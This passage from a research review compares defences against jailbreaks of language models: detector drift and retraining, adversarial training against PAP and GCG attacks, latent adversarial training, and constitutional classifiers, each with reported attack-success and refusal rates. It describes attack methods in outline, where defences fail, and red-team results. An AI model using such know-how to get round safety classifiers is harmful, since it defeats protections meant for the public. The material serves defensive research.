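The approach assumes the developer can identify successful attacks soon after they happen. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges than against misuse where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

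### How quickly a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes when it isn't retrained. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

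Retraining the detector every week raised the share of jailbreaks it caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. The retrained detector did equally well when it learned from its own predictions instead of human labels. Carmon and colleagues had found something similar when they trained image classifiers on pseudo-labelled photographs.

However, the dataset favours retraining. About 3000 of its jailbreaks combine one of only 76 distinct prompts with a new harmful request, so a retrained detector had often seen the same prompt before. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. They warn that self-labelling fails when a completely new kind of attack appears. The detector would label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

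A second method, built for such attacks, checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other requests known to be harmful. It found some new attacks that the retrained detector missed. Over the whole dataset, though, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%.

### Adversarial training of the language model

Developers can also train the language model itself to refuse attacks. *MixAT* (2025) compares models trained on two very different attack strategies. PAP rephrases a harmful request persuasively, and GCG uses an automated search to find tokens to add to it. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, against the open model Zephyr-7B. The last column gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of the tested methods worked, which is 100% minus the union accuracy.

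| Training | PAP test | GCG test | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| PAP examples | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| GCG examples | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

Training on PAP examples provides 35% of the gain against GCG that training on GCG examples does, and training on GCG examples provides 26% of the gain against PAP that training on PAP examples does. Both shares are within the range seen for unlike perturbation types on images, and far below the near-complete transfer between attack variants in *Rapid Response*. They are rough estimates, because different groups trained the two models and the underlying figures move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 test requests.

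In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks by people hired to attack their models did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports that transfer to unseen attacks depends on which attacks are used for training, and suggests that similarity of meaning may matter more than similarity of form.

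Adding examples of known attacks to the training data can also make little difference. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens), rejected an average of 96.58% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG examples. Training on the plain requests alone gave 96.44%, with almost the same rate of needless refusals, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.32%. These averages can hide differences between individual attacks, but they suggest that this defence needs little attack-specific data. This may be because the underlying model can already recognise harmful requests, so training only has to strengthen its response to them.

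### Attacks on internal representations

Latent adversarial training avoids attack text altogether. A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and then transforms these vectors layer by layer. The vectors can change by small amounts in any direction, so PGD and norm limits become usable again. In the version described by *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), training solves

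$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ computes the internal vectors for a prompt $x$, $g_\theta$ turns them into a response, $y$ is a harmless response and $\tilde y$ a harmful one. The inner attack takes 16 PGD steps to make the harmful response more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the outer step trains the model to do the opposite. Training requires prompts paired with both kinds of response, but no jailbreaks.

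*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is an early paper on latent adversarial training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) replaces the projected gradient descent (PGD) search with a more specific perturbation that removes the internal feature associated with refusal.

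The norm limit gives no guarantee about text. Most altered vectors don't correspond to any real input, and a written attack can move the vectors further than the limit allows. In the *MixAT* tests, one latent method left Zephyr-7B open to at least one attack on 97.5% of requests. Another lowered this to 52.5%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.2% to 22.9%. Latent training worked better on Llama 3 8B, where a published model was open to at least one attack on 40.0% of requests, compared with 90.0% without a defence.

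*MixAT* doesn't report Shapley values, but its results are enough to calculate them for two kinds of training on Zephyr-7B: PAP examples and PGD-style changes to the embeddings of plain harmful requests. The table's first three columns give the change in percentage points from the undefended model. For attacks, this is the change in the share of requests on which the model resists the attack. For safe requests that look unsafe, in the last row, it is the change in the share that the model answers.

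| Test | PAP only | Embedding changes only | Both | Value of PAP data | Value of embedding changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | +85.0 | +62.5 | +85.0 | 53.75 | 31.25 |
| GCG | +30.0 | +72.5 | +75.0 | 16.25 | 58.75 |
| Any attack | +22.5 | +32.5 | +77.5 | 33.75 | 43.75 |
| Safe requests | −4.8 | −48.8 | −51.6 | −3.8 | −47.8 |

PAP data are worth more on the PAP test, as matched data usually are, but the embedding changes are worth more against GCG and against an attacker who can choose any method. Against that attacker, the gain from training on both is far larger than the sum of the separate gains.

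The last row changes the ranking if a lost answer to a safe request counts as much as a blocked attack. By additivity, PAP data then has a total value of about 30 points, and the embedding changes have a total value of about −4. Some of the apparent robustness from embedding changes therefore comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. A valuation for language-model defences has to include harmless requests or compare defences at the same refusal rate.

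Applying the embedding changes to PAP examples, rather than training on the two separately, lowered the rate at which any attack succeeded from 22.5% to 15.0%. It also raised the share of safe requests that the model answered from 47.2% to 74.0%. Adding GCG examples lowered the attack success rate further, to 7.5%, but took eight times as much computation and reduced the share of safe requests answered to 56.4%.

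*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies another weakness of latent training: its simulated failures cover too narrow a range of behaviour. The paper's version produces more varied harmful responses from plain harmful requests, without prior knowledge of any jailbreak strategy.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started from rules instead of observed attacks. Their "constitution" lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, it separates purifying restricted chemicals for chemical weapons from explaining school chemistry. A language model generates requests and responses for every category, and other steps translate, paraphrase or disguise them using known jailbreak techniques. The developer uses this data to train one classifier for requests and another for responses. The training data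 still include known attack techniques, but the developer can cover a new kind of harm by rewriting the rules, without waiting for examples.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from the training augmentation. The classifiers cut attack success from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5000 conversations sampled, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. The attack success figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers appear to have set the blocking thresholds using the same jailbreaks.

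Human attackers spent more than 3000 hours trying to break an earlier version. None of the 113 reported attacks obtained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its robustness can't be assumed for the later version, which has a low refusal rate.

More training data and more kinds of augmentation generally improved detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues also report that robustness dropped when they left out the harmless rules. This makes sense because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate, which lets more attacks through.

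*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which improved mainly through changes to the classifiers. It evaluates each response together with its request, and a very small classifier selects exchanges for closer inspection using the protected model's internal activations. The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

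| System | Computation, relative to first row (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100.0 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Request and response judged together | 150.0 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Two-stage version using internal activations | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

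The savings in computation are clear, but the robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. The last system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the expected number would be 3.7, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert attackers who adapted to the two-stage version found ways past it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

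The small classifier trained on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more did not improve it. Extra data had helped the larger fine-tuned classifiers in 2025, so the value of more attack examples seems to depend on the size of the model, as it does for images.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to a classifier with public weights. Its rules specify the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security work. The training data include examples from both sides of each boundary.

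### Which image results apply to text

The linear relation between an example's value and the mix of test attacks holds unchanged for text. Matched data again has an advantage, though this accounts for anywhere from almost none to most of the gain. The gap between matched and union tests also reappears.

There is much less evidence about individual examples. None of these studies calculates Shapley values or influence scores for jailbreaks, and generated attacks would make such values hard to interpret. If 1000 similar attacks are generated from one observed attack, the symmetric Shapley formula might give the original very little credit. The ordered rule would credit the original for what it adds on its own, but not for making the others possible. A developer who pays people to report new jailbreaks would have to value each report together with everything generated from it, as a single player.

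Evidence on forgetting is also missing. *Rapid Response* introduces all six strategies at once, so it can't show whether updating a guard for one strategy weakens it against an earlier one, as happened with image networks. Introducing the strategies one at a time on the same benchmark could test this. Testing the guard on each new strategy before training on it would also measure how well it handles an attack unlike those in its training data.
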